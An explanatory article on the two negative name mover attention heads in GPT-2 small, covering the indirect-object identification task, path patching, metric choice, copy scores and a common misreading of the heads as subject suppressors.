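# Negative name mover heads in GPT-2 small: the two attention heads that push against the correct name

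## The name-completion task and the parts of GPT-2 small involved

Negative name mover heads are two attention heads, labeled 10.7 and 11.10, in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Researchers found them while studying how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary", and GPT-2 small almost always scores it above "John", even though these two heads lower the score of "Mary".

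In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found the two heads while trying to explain how the model does the whole task. The paper is in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out how a neural network computes its outputs by studying its parts. Most of the terms and measures that later work applies to the two heads come from this paper.

### The sentences

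The task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. Each sentence introduces two people, describes one giving something to the other, and stops just before the recipient's name. In the example, Mary is the indirect object (IO) and John is the subject (S). John's name occurs twice, so S1 is the first mention and S2 is the second. END is the last position, here the word "to", where the model has to produce the next word. The correct answer is always the name that occurs only once.

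Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, with names from a list of 100 English first names and places and objects from a list of common words. In two of the templates, the subject says something after an argument instead of giving something, but the names follow the same pattern. Each template comes in both name orders, "Mary and John" and "John and Mary", so the order does not reveal the answer. Every word that fills a slot is a single token, which is a word or piece of a word that the model reads and predicts as one unit. Sentences from the same template therefore line up token by token, which makes it possible to average over them. The resulting distribution of sentences is called p_IOI.

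### From tokens to scores

GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters and 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, for a total of 144 heads. A head's label gives its layer and then its position in that layer, both counted from zero. Head 10.7 is therefore in the second-to-last layer and head 11.10 is in the last, so little of the model's computation happens after them.

For every token position, the model keeps a vector of 768 numbers called the residual stream. It starts as a representation of the token and its position. In each layer, the attention heads read from the stream and add vectors to it, as does the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself. At any point, it is the sum of the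 starting vector and everything that earlier layers have written. The heads in a layer run in parallel and each adds a separate term to this sum, so it makes sense to ask what a single head contributes.

These terms can push in opposite directions. A layer's output stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads do this by reading information and writing its negative. They suspected that these heads, which attend mainly to the current token, were doing a kind of memory management. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 differ in that, at END, they act on a name from much earlier in the sentence.

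An attention head moves information between positions, and its weights divide into two parts that one can study separately. The QK part (for query and key) determines where the head looks. At END it compares the vector there with the vector at each position up to that point, and it turns the results into attention weights that add up to 1. The OV part (for output and value) determines what the head writes. It is a fixed matrix that converts the vector at the position the head looks at into the vector that the head adds at END. With x_j for the stream at position j, as the head reads it, and A_j for the attention weight on that position:

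output at END = Σ_j A_j · W_OV x_j

where the weights A_j are the softmax, over all positions j, of the scores x_ENDᵀ W_QK x_j. (Softmax makes a list of numbers positive and scales them to add up to 1.)

If nearly all of a head's attention falls on "Mary", its output is close to W_OV applied to the vector at Mary's position, so W_OV determines whether the head raises or lowers the score of "Mary". Two heads can therefore attend to the same name in the same sentence and have opposite effects on its score. This is how the negative name mover heads differ from the name mover heads, which attend to the indirect object and raise its score.

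After the last layer the model normalises the vector at END and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This matrix holds one direction for each token in the vocabulary, 50,257 of them in the default configuration that Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, lists for GPT-2. The result is one raw score per token, the logit. A head that writes along the direction for "Mary" raises Mary's logit, and a head that writes against that direction lowers it. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

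P(t) = exp(logit of t) / Σ_u exp(logit of u)

### The logit difference and how well the model does

The main measure of performance is the logit difference, the logit of IO minus the logit of S at END. It is positive when the correct name has the higher score. The sum under the fraction in the softmax is the same for both names, so it cancels when one divides one probability by the other:

P(IO) / P(S) = exp(logit of IO − logit of S)

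The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook that comes with TransformerLens, a software library for examining the internals of language models, runs GPT-2 small on the prompt "After John and Mary went to the store ...". The model gives "Mary" a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70.07%, and "John" a logit of 15.35 and a probability of 4.54%. The logits differ by 2.74, which makes "Mary" exp(2.74), or about 15.5, times as likely as "John". Dividing the two probabilities gives nearly the same figure. "the" ranks between the two names with 4.67%, and "them" and "his" are slightly less likely than "John".

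The logit difference compares only the two names, so it isolates the model's ability to choose between them from its ability to tell whether a name, an article or a pronoun should come next. However, it would not detect a head that lowered the logits of "Mary" and "John" by the same amount, however much probability that head shifted to "the". A head counts as harmful on this measure only if it lowers IO relative to S.

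Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences from p_IOI. Since exp(3.56) is about 35, the odds in favour of the correct name were roughly 35 to 1. Strictly, this is the geometric mean of the odds, because the averaging happens on a logarithmic scale. A head that lowered the logit difference by one unit would cut those odds to about 13 to 1. The model scored IO above S in 99.3% of the sentences. The mean probability of IO was only 49%, and since S is much less likely than IO, most of the remaining probability must go to words other than the two names.

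The logit difference varies widely between prompts. Across the eight prompts in the TransformerLens notebook it ranges from 1.72 to 5.77, although the mean, 3.55, almost matches the figure for the large random sample. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, a blog post by ronakrm, tests all of the roughly 9 million sentences that the original templates and word lists allow when the subject's name comes first. GPT-2 small scored the subject higher than the indirect object in 1.348% of them, about twice the error rate in the random sample, which mixed both orders of names. The errors are also concentrated on particular names. When Lisa is the subject and Katie is the indirect object, the model scores the two names almost equally on average, with a mean logit difference of 0.02.

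*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.6% accuracy for GPT-2 small on 4,096 prompts. Five other models with the same architecture, which differ from one another only in their random seed, scored between 98.9% and 99.8%. High accuracy on this task is therefore not specific to the training run that produced GPT-2 small.

GPT-2 small scores lower under a stricter test. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) let the model write out its top-scoring continuation and counted a success only if the first word was the indirect object's name. The model passed on 79.7% of 300 prompts, and on 79.7% to 85.7% when they repeated the test with five random seeds. Most failures in the main run involved a single object. The model failed 42 of the 45 prompts in which somebody hands over "the keys", but only 19 of the other 255. The near-perfect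 score on the looser test therefore supports only the narrower claim that the model ranks the right name above the wrong one, and heads 10.7 and 11.10 work against this ranking.

### Reference sentences and knockout

One way to learn what a head contributes is to switch it off and measure how the logit difference changes, which Wang and colleagues call a knockout. They replaced the head's output with its average over a set of reference sentences, a method known as mean ablation. They chose this over setting the output to zero because zeroing gave noisy results. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on the head's usual output as a constant background, so removing it can disturb computations unrelated to names.

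The reference sentences use the same templates, but with three unrelated names instead of two. An example would be "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". These sentences are still grammatical, but no name occurs twice and no single person is the obvious recipient. p_ABC denotes the distribution of these sentences.

Averaging keeps whatever is constant across the reference sentences and removes whatever varies. Suppose a head's output carries two pieces of information, that a name comes next and that the name is Mary. Averaging over many sentences with different names keeps the first and removes the second. When the head is knocked out, the rest of the model therefore still receives the information that a name comes next, but not which name.

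Averaging over p_ABC rather than p_IOI matters because every sentence in p_IOI repeats a name. The signal that some name has occurred twice is therefore constant in p_IOI and would survive averaging, and the rest of the model could use it to solve the task. No name repeats in p_ABC, so an average over p_ABC does not contain that signal.

Wang and colleagues also computed a separate average for each template, because the same position may hold a verb in one template and a noun in another. Averaging across templates would blur grammatical information that a knockout is supposed to preserve.

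When head 10.7 is knocked out, it therefore still adds a vector at END, but that vector is its average output at that position in sentences of the same form and has nothing to do with Mary in particular. If the head normally pushes "Mary" down relative to "John", the knockout should directly raise the logit difference. The later layers then run on the altered stream, so the total change also includes any resulting changes in their output. Path patching, the method that first singled out the two heads, avoids this by substituting a head's output from a p_ABC sentence along chosen routes only.

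### The circuit in outline

A circuit here is a subset of a model's components that accounts for some behaviour, and researchers test it by knocking out everything else. The circuit that Wang and colleagues propose for IOI contains 26 of the 144 heads and follows the simple rule about repeated names fairly closely. Some heads detect at S2 that John's name has already occurred. Others carry this information to END, where it reduces the name mover heads' attention to both mentions of John. The name mover heads then attend mostly to Mary and copy her name to the output. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 write in the opposite direction and lower Mary's score. Wang and colleagues tentatively suggest that this is hedging, which keeps the loss low when the model makes a mistake.

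## Finding the two heads by path patching

Wang and colleagues worked backward from the model's output, first looking for attention heads that directly affect the final scores. They devised path patching for this search because ordinary activation patching does not isolate a head's direct effect. The search found heads 10.7 and 11.10 as well as the name movers.

### The trouble with ordinary activation patching

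In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one sentence, saves a component's output, and pastes it into a run on a similar sentence. If the scores change, the component carries some information that differs between the two sentences. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that such a patch, like a knockout, normally affects every component in the layers that follow.

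Ordinary patching of head 10.7 alters the residual stream read by all 12 heads in layer 11, including 11.10. If 11.10 then lowers the logit for "Mary" more than before, the measured change combines 10.7's direct effect with 11.10's response. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that ordinary patching cannot distinguish. In one, a head affects the output only through a later head. In the other, it affects the output directly while a later head reads the same signal and amplifies or cancels it.

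Such reactions are large on this task. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the three main name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads changed their outputs. The negative heads pushed less strongly against the correct name, and head 10.7's direct effect even became positive. The three name movers would therefore look almost dispensable if judged by the total effect of removing them, even though they do the most to promote the correct name.

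Ordinary patching can also make a component appear to do something it does not do. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) studies models given prompts with contradictory examples. Some heads encode the conflict, and others resolve it. Pasting in activations from a prompt without the conflict leaves nothing to resolve, so the heads that encode the conflict wrongly appear to resolve it. The study therefore identified the resolving heads by their direct contribution to the logits.

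### The steps of path patching

Path patching confines the change to chosen routes through the model. For the first search, Wang and colleagues chose the routes from a head to the output that pass through no other attention head, though they may pass through MLPs. A head's influence along these routes is its direct effect.

The method needs an original sentence, a replacement sentence, a sender (the head under test) and a receiver (the place where its influence is to arrive). It then goes as follows:

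1. Run the model on both sentences and save the activations.
2. Start a new run on the original sentence. Hold every attention head at its saved output from the original sentence, except the sender, which gets its output from the replacement sentence.
3. Let the MLPs and layer norms recompute on the altered stream.
4. Record the value that the receiver takes in this run.
5. Run the original sentence once more, overwrite only the receiver with the recorded value, and let everything after it compute normally. Compare the logit difference with that of the unpatched model.

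Unlike ordinary patching, path patching holds the other heads fixed. A later head's output stays the same even if the residual stream it reads has changed, so the patch has no effect through that head.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths through a network. They also showed that it computes a deterministic version of a path-specific effect, a term from Judea Pearl's work on causal inference.

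### Head 10.7 on one pair of sentences

In this example, the original prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the replacement is "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". Both have 14 tokens and differ only in the names, so END is the same position in each. The sender is head 10.7 at END, and the receiver is the final residual stream at END, just before the last layer norm.

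Write a for the vector that 10.7 adds at END in the Mary sentence, a′ for the one it adds in the Anna sentence, and d = a′ − a for the change. Let r be the stream at END in the Mary sentence once all the heads in layer 10 have written to it. M₁₀ and M₁₁ stand for the MLPs of the last two layers, each with its layer norm, and H₁₁ is the summed output of the layer 11 heads in the Mary sentence. The unpatched model computes

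s = r + M₁₀(r)

final stream = s + H₁₁ + M₁₁(s + H₁₁)

and the patched run computes

s′ = r + d + M₁₀(r + d)

final stream′ = s′ + H₁₁ + M₁₁(s′ + H₁₁).

H₁₁ is the same in both, whereas ordinary activation patching would recompute it from s′. For this sender, that is the only difference between the two methods, because the heads in layers 0 to 9 come before the change and the other heads in layer 10 run in parallel with it, so their outputs would stay the same even without freezing. Head 11.10 has no attention heads after it, so patching it at END with the same pair of sentences gives identical results with either method.

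The last step is trivial for this receiver because only the final layer norm and the unembedding come after it. This step matters when the receiver is earlier in the model, for example at the query input of a name mover, because the new value then changes what the later layers compute.

### Reading the sign

The result for one pair is the patched logit difference minus the original one. In the Anna sentence, any information about names in head 10.7's output is about Anna, Peter or Susan. Patching that output into the Mary sentence removes the head's information about Mary and John without changing the rest of the sentence's processing.

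The patch lowers the logit difference if the head had been helping "Mary" against "John", and raises it if the head had been working against "Mary". For example, if the logit difference rose from 3.5 to 4.5 (invented numbers), the head's output on the original sentence had lowered it by one unit relative to the head's output on the other sentence.

Path patching measures the difference between two outputs, so a constant preference for one name drops out if the head writes it in both sentences. The replacement output is not perfectly neutral, because a vector that pushes against "Anna" might also push slightly against "Mary". Averaging over many pairs with random names evens out these effects.

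Wang and colleagues paste activations from the altered sentence into the original, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising. They call the reverse, pasting original activations into the altered sentence, denoising. Denoising gives effects with the opposite signs. Restoring a negative name mover head's original output lowers the score, so the head has a negative effect.

### The search over all heads

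Wang and colleagues ran this test at END for every head and averaged the change in logit difference. Only a few heads, all in the final layers, had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0, the name movers, greatly reduced the logit difference, while patching 10.7 or 11.10, the negative name movers, greatly increased it.

General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the rises in logit difference. Damage tends to make the two names' logits more equal, which would pull a positive logit difference toward zero. Replacing the output of head 10.7 or 11.10 instead made the model prefer the correct name more strongly.

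The result applies only to sentences of this form. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues stress that path patching supports no claims outside the tested distribution, so the search alone does not show that the two heads oppose correct answers in general.

### Choosing the replacement sentences

The replacement determines which information the patch removes. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) even says that the altered prompt "essentially defines the task".

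In an example from GPT-2 small, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", which the model completed with a number 88.1% of the time. Adding random noise to the input of head 5.6 lowered this to 82.5%, but giving it an input with a different number left it at 88.0%. They took this as consistent with the head helping to recognise that a number is present, whatever its value. Similarly, swapping names preserves the signal that a name comes next, as the knockouts do.

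Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to alter an IOI sentence. Swapping the roles of the two people traces both the value and the position of the indirect object. Moving the names while keeping their roles traces only the value. Replacing all three names, as Wang and colleagues did, is the broadest option and suits a search for every relevant component.

Zhang and Nanda (2023) show the difference in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, where they ran ordinary activation patching on the IOI task. They pasted head outputs from the original sentence into the altered one, averaged the effects over 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect lay at least two standard deviations from the mean. When they changed only S2, to the indirect object's name, and measured effects by logit difference, they detected both negative heads but only one of the three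 name movers, 9.9. The other helpful heads they detected, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, act earlier in the circuit.

When they instead replaced S1 and IO with random names and left S2 alone, the detected heads were exactly 9.6, 9.9, 10.0, 10.7 and 11.10. This changes the names but keeps their positions, so it singles out the heads that deal with the names themselves. Ordinary patching can therefore find the same five heads if the replacement is well chosen. But it would be hard to know in advance that this was the right replacement, and the effects still include responses by later heads.

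Using random noise instead of a real word can make a helpful head look harmful. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the representation of S2, head 0.10 appeared harmful on both the probability of the correct name and a measure of the whole output distribution. On normal sentences, this head helps by signalling that the subject's name has occurred before. The noise largely destroyed the head's usual attention pattern, and the head did not appear harmful when they used real names.

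### Choosing the metric

Zhang and Nanda also compared scoring the same patches by the logit difference, the probability of the correct name, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Whether the negative heads appeared at all depended on which metric they used.

| Names altered | Opponents found by logit difference | By probability | By KL divergence |
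|---|---|---|---|
| S2 becomes IO | 10.7, 11.10 | 10.7 only | 10.7, 11.10 |
| S1 and IO become random names | 10.7, 11.10 | none | none |
| All three become random names | 10.7, 11.10 | none | not reported |

Probability fails as a metric here because it cannot go below zero. With S2 altered, the original indirect object had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. The mean effect across heads was 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.015, which put the detection threshold at −0.027. To reach it, a head would have had to remove nearly all the remaining probability, and head 11.10 fell short at −0.022. With all three names replaced, the starting probability was 0.0005, which left almost no room for a negative effect.

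The same push on a logit can thus have a large or negligible effect on the probability. In the TransformerLens example, "Mary" has a probability of 70%, and lowering its logit by one while the others stay fixed would reduce that to 46%. If the probability started at 3%, the same push would reduce it to about 1%.

This floor is a particular problem for denoising. Wang and colleagues started from the intact model, which gives the correct name a probability of about one half, so the probability can rise or fall. It would still be a poor measure, since it also changes when a head affects other words, such as "the" or "them", and it barely changes once it is close to 1.

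Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several metrics, because each takes little compute compared with running the model, and they trust the logit difference most where the metrics disagree. They warn that it can still mislead, because it rises whether the correct name's score goes up or the wrong name's score goes down. In denoising, where the altered sentence usually makes the model favour the wrong name, a patch that merely damages the model can look like an improvement. They therefore recommend also checking the scores of the individual answers. For 10.7, this means checking whether the patch raises the score for "Mary" or only lowers the score for "John".

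KL divergence can reveal opposing heads that the other two metrics miss. Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 small on another task, completing a year so that it is later than one given earlier in the sentence. With real years as replacements, head 10.7 appeared to oppose the correct answer only under KL divergence.

An average can also hide effects. If a head helps in half the sentences and hurts in the other half, its mean effect on the logit difference may be close to zero. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore prefer measures in which opposite effects don't cancel, such as average KL divergence. But we need the sign of the effect to find heads that push against the correct name, so it makes sense to keep the signed average and also look at the spread across sentences.

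### Positions, number of pairs and MLPs

Only the sender's output at END can directly affect the scores there. Anything head 10.7 writes at an earlier position could reach END only through another head, and path patching blocks those routes.

Position matters more in ordinary patching and in methods that give a component one score for the whole sentence. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) points out that scores with opposite signs at different positions can cancel when added, leaving an important component with a score near zero. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measured this loss for connections between components in five models and found that 7–13% of the total cancelled. The average loss is modest, but an individual component could lose much more.

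Wang and colleagues averaged over more than 200 pairs of sentences. If the pairs are independent, the standard error of the mean is about one fourteenth of the standard deviation across pairs, which is easily small enough for effects this large. Later studies often use more pairs. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), on protein language models, averaged over 500 pairs and repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds. A larger sample is also more likely to include rare sentences on which a head behaves differently.

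The search takes little compute in a model of this size. Each pair requires two runs to save the activations and one patched run per head, or 29,200 runs for 200 pairs and 144 heads. Researchers who work with larger models often estimate the effects from gradients instead, which is faster but less accurate. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) tried such an estimate on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The estimate ranked head 4.11 as the 27th most important, whereas exact activation patching ranked it 7th. Since the exact search is feasible here, there is little reason to accept such errors.

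Wang and colleagues let the MLPs recompute, so a head's "direct" effect includes routes that pass through MLPs. For head 10.7, it combines four routes: straight to the final stream, through the layer 10 MLP, through the layer 11 MLP, and through both. Head 11.10 has two routes, and a head in layer 9 has eight. Variengien, who co-wrote the paper, later described the MLPs as black boxes in all of its experiments. If they amplify or weaken what a head writes, the result includes that change without showing where it happened.

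Freezing the MLPs too would leave only the direct path to the output and the final layer norm. The result would be close to comparing direct logit attributions, which split the final scores into each component's contribution. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, object that existing path patching acts on groups of paths that share connections. Their alternative alters one complete path at a time, from input to output, and recovered the known IOI circuit.

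*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) adapts the freezing step from Wang and colleagues but freezes only the attention weights, so heads still attend to the same positions while the information they carry can change. In its measurements, patching a model's whole state kept 90% of its effect under this restriction. If head 10.7 were patched this way, layer 11 heads could pass on altered information, so the result would no longer be a direct effect as defined here.

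### Ranking heads without losing the opponents

A researcher who uses the right method and metric can still miss the two heads by looking only at the top of the results. Sorting the heads by how far the logit difference falls puts the name movers first and 10.7 and 11.10 last, below all the heads that do nearly nothing.

The omission also makes an incomplete explanation look complete. Suppose that some components of a model add 6 units to the logit difference and others subtract 2.5, for a total of 3.5. Someone who found only positive contributions worth 3.5 units would seem to have explained everything, while missing more than a third of the positive contributions and all of the negative ones. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this difficulty as "an unsolved problem". One proposed remedy is KL divergence, which penalises departures in either direction but also registers variation unrelated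 to the task.

Work from 2025 has not settled this question. A benchmark for circuit-finding methods offers two scores, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains when to use each. The first rewards circuits for including components that improve performance, while the second rewards them for matching how strongly the full model prefers the correct answer. The second is more useful for explaining the whole algorithm, including unwanted behaviour. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) criticises how the benchmark applies this second score. The benchmark ranks components by absolute importance, so a method that correctly identifies components that strongly oppose the correct answer adds them early, which lowers the circuit's performance and worsens its score.

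A search over single heads only needs to rank them by the absolute size of their effect and record the sign. Not every negative score is meaningful, however. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) split predictions into contributions from very many small components and found that, in one model, the opposing contributions typically totaled twenty times the net result but were spread too thinly to form a rival circuit. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 differ because each has one of the few large direct effects in GPT-2 small.

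## Checking what the heads attend to and what they write

Path patching shows that heads 10.7 and 11.10 reduce the logit difference, but a head can do this by lowering the score of "Mary", raising the score of "John", or changing both. To distinguish these cases, Wang and colleagues examined which names the heads attend to at END and what they write about those names.

The four heads in the table below are invented. Each raises or lowers a name's logit by 3 when it gives that name all its attention, and by proportionally less when it gives the name only part of its attention.

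| Invented head | Attention to IO | Attention to S1 and S2 | Effect at full attention | Change in IO | Change in S | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 0.6 | 0.1 | +3 | +1.8 | +0.3 | +1.5 |
| Negative name mover | 0.6 | 0.1 | −3 | −1.8 | −0.3 | −1.5 |
| Subject copier | 0.1 | 0.6 | +3 | +0.3 | +1.8 | −1.5 |
| Subject suppressor | 0.1 | 0.6 | −3 | −0.3 | −1.8 | +1.5 |

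The negative name mover changes the IO logit by 0.6 × (−3) = −1.8 and the S logit by 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3. The logit difference therefore changes by −1.8 − (−0.3) = −1.5. The remaining 0.3 of the attention goes to other words and does not affect either name's logit in this example.

The subject copier reduces the logit difference by exactly the same amount, although it raises the logits of both names and attends mostly to the subject. Telling the two heads apart requires knowing both which name each one attends to and whether it raises or lowers that name's logit.

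### Where the heads attend

Wang and colleagues found that the three name movers attend strongly to the indirect object, with an average attention probability of 0.59 over p_IOI. That average does not include 10.7 and 11.10. Wang and colleagues say these two heads "share all the same properties" as the name movers, except that they write in the opposite direction and have a high copy score only when the sign of their weights is flipped.

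The TransformerLens notebook includes a separate check on a single sentence, "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". It shows the attention patterns of the three heads that add most to the logit difference and the three that subtract most from it. Both types of name mover attend to Mary. This example illustrates the pattern but doesn't provide an average across sentences.

The notebook also warns against reading too much into attention patterns. A head that attends to "Mary" moves information from Mary's position, and by layer 10 the vector there may hold information about much more than the word itself. The vector at a full stop, for example, may hold a summary of the sentence. Attention patterns narrow down where a head's information comes from, but we have to examine the head's output to learn what it does with that information.

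### What they write on the task

To measure the output, Wang and colleagues projected it onto the direction of each name:

score for name N = ⟨h(X), W_U[N]⟩

Here h(X) is the vector that the head writes at END on sentence X, and W_U[N] is the unembedding vector for the name N (IO or S). The score is negative if the head writes against the name. The paper plots this score against the head's attention to the same name. For S, this is the total attention on S1 and S2. Because each name has its own points, the plot distinguishes lowering the IO logit from raising the S logit.

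The more a name mover attended to a name, the more it wrote in that name's direction (correlation above 0.81, N = 500). According to the paper, the negative heads write in the opposite direction of the names they attend to, so their scores should become more negative as attention increases. Since they attend to IO, as the name movers do, they reduce the logit difference mainly by lowering the IO logit.

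Part of such a correlation follows from the attention weights, since doubling the attention to "Mary" doubles Mary's term in the head's output. The terms for different names also have the same sign and similar sizes, which is the informative part. If W_OV turned each name into a vector unrelated to that name's unembedding direction, the points would show no common slope.

Wang and colleagues note that the score also leaves out the final layer norm, which rescales the residual stream before the unembedding, so these products are not on the right scale. They tried several ways of approximating the layer norm and got similar plots and correlations.

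### The copy score

The plot covers only what the heads do on IOI sentences, where they give most names only part of their attention. The copy score instead tests what a head's weights would do with a name if the head attended to nothing else. Wang and colleagues computed it as follows:

1. Run the model and take the residual stream at the position of a name, just after the first MLP.
2. Multiply this vector by the head's OV matrix. The result is what the head would write if all its attention fell on that vector.
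3. Apply the final layer norm and the unembedding to get a score for every token in the vocabulary.
4. Check whether the name is among the five highest-scoring tokens.

The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples that pass the last step. All three name movers scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%.

To compute the negative copy score, one multiplies the OV matrix by −1 and repeats the procedure. This reverses the ranking of the tokens, apart from the effect of the constant that the final layer norm adds. A name that reaches the top five with the sign flipped is therefore one of the five tokens that the real head lowers most. The negative name movers scored 98% on this test, compared with 12% for an average head.

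With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a random ranking would put a given name in the top five about once in 10,000 tries. The average head's 12% is far above that, so it is a more demanding baseline. The 1,000 samples are not fully independent because the sentences use only 100 different names, so a score of 98% is best read as meaning the result holds for nearly all the names on the list.

If "Mary" is among the five tokens a head lowers most, the ranking also shows that the head acts on that name in particular. A negative projection score alone doesn't show this, because a head that lowered every logit by the same amount would also give "Mary" a negative score but leave the model's probabilities unchanged.

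Heads 10.7 and 11.10 read the residual stream nine or ten layers after the first MLP, when other components have added to it. The vector just after the first MLP has the advantage of holding mostly the token's identity, and that MLP appears to be essential to the representation. When Wang and colleagues knocked it out, the logit difference changed sign, whereas knocking out any other single MLP had little effect. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a later study of these heads, also passes token embeddings through the first MLP before analysing the weights.

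The copy score covers names in general, but it uses a simplified input and assumes perfect attention. The plot complements it by using the heads' real inputs and attention, though only on this task.

*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) introduces MAPS, another method that relies on weights, which scores how well a head's weights implement a given relation between input and output tokens. MAPS gives the same classification, with all three name movers copying names and both negative heads implementing the suppression variant of that relation. Like the copy score, MAPS does not show whether a head will attend to a name in a particular sentence. Head 8.11 scores 0.88 for name copying but is not among the 26 heads in the IOI circuit.

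The negative heads also push against correct tokens that aren't names. Wang and colleagues ran the model on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens, so the next token in the second half was predictable from the first half. The negative heads wrote against the correct next token, while most of the name movers and backup name movers wrote toward it. A later analysis of the weights over the whole vocabulary found that the opposing effect extends well beyond names.

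### The "subject suppressor" misreading

Some descriptions of the circuit get the role of head 10.7 backwards and say that it suppresses the subject. A clear example appears in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a language model runs experiments on attention heads and explains what they do. They worried that such a model might repeat published findings from memory, so they asked two models what they knew about the IOI circuit.

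The appendix prints an answer from OpenAI's GPT-5 that lists L10H7 as a "Negative name mover (subject suppressor)" that attends to the subject's name and directly lowers its logit. Near the end, the answer repeats that the head suppresses the subject further "if needed". It does not mention the other negative head, 11.10. The printed answer from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 does not contain this error, but only because it leaves out both negative heads.

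GPT-5's description conflicts with the path patching result that first singled out head 10.7. John is the wrong answer, so a head that lowered the logit for "John" would raise the logit difference, as in the last row of the table of invented heads. Replacing that head's output would then make the model worse at the task, but replacing 10.7's output made it better.

GPT-5 made this error. Haklay and colleagues' table of the circuit correctly describes 10.7 and 11.10 as writing against the names they attend to. Their study used GPT-5 to match the system's explanations to a list of published ones. Its input for that task included the correct description, so its faulty recall need not have affected the scores.

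People make the same mistake. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) says that negative name movers "suppress the competing name". In its example, "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to", the competing name is Alice, the subject, but these heads push against Bob, the correct answer. The experiments don't depend on this description, because they measure how the logit difference changes when groups of heads are removed.

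Other papers describe the direction of the heads' effect correctly. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes the heads as decreasing the logit of IO, and *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) describes them as writing against names that earlier components have begun to copy.

The mistake is easy to make because heads that do oppose the subject exist, including in the same circuit:

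- The S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) reduce the name movers' attention to the subject. They work by changing where other heads look. GPT-5's answer wrongly has heads of this type write against the subject's logit as well.
- Head 9.7, one of the backup name movers, attends to S2 and writes negatively, according to Wang and colleagues. Of all the heads in the circuit, it comes closest to the description that GPT-5 gave of 10.7.
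- In GPT-2 medium, a larger model from the same family, head 19.1 is a negative mover head that lowers the subject and so helps with the task. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) contrasts it explicitly with the heads in GPT-2 small, which lower IO and hurt performance.
- Pythia-160M, a model of similar size to GPT-2 small, has both kinds. In Haklay and colleagues' summary of earlier work on it, head 8.9 lowers the subject and head 9.5 lowers the indirect object.

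Head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium also writes against the name it attends to, but it attends to the subject, so it helps the correct name. "Negative" therefore describes the sign of what a head writes, and whether that helps or hurts depends on the name it attends to. The study traced what makes 19.1 attend to the subject and found that it relies on a mostly different set of earlier heads than the positive movers do.

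### A second mention of the indirect object

In ordinary IOI sentences the correct name occurs only once, so attention to the name "Mary" can't be distinguished from attention to its position. An experiment posted on an online forum in August 2026 separated the two by repeating the correct name in a place name. It compared sentences such as "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to" with versions in which the park had a neutral name, such as "Cedar Park". Eight templates and 16 pairs of names gave 128 matched pairs of sentences.

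The model mostly did not treat "Mary" as a repeated name and discard it, even though a literal reading of the circuit's rule suggests it would. The logit difference fell by only 0.23 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.84 across pairs (p = 0.0024). The model preferred the correct name in 94.5% of sentences, down from 95.4%.

The early heads that detect repeated tokens put an average attention of about 0.53 to 0.57 on the original "Mary" from the extra one, so a failure to detect the repetition does not explain this result. The S-inhibition heads mostly kept attending to S2, although two of them shifted noticeably toward the extra mention.

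Wang and colleagues had found a much larger effect with a different kind of repetition. They inserted a sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the sentence in which John gives something away. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases instead of 0.7%. Inserting a sentence about the subject instead raised the logit difference slightly, to 3.64, so the extra length did not cause the drop. The second "Mary" is a person who does something in these sentences but part of a place name in "Mary Park". That may explain the difference in effect size, but the two experiments also used different templates and names, and neither tested this explanation directly.

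The forum experiment also recorded where the later heads attended at END. The name movers still attended mostly to the original "Mary". The negative name movers shifted their attention toward the extra mention much more than the name movers did. The experimenter mentioned this as an aside and did not explain it.

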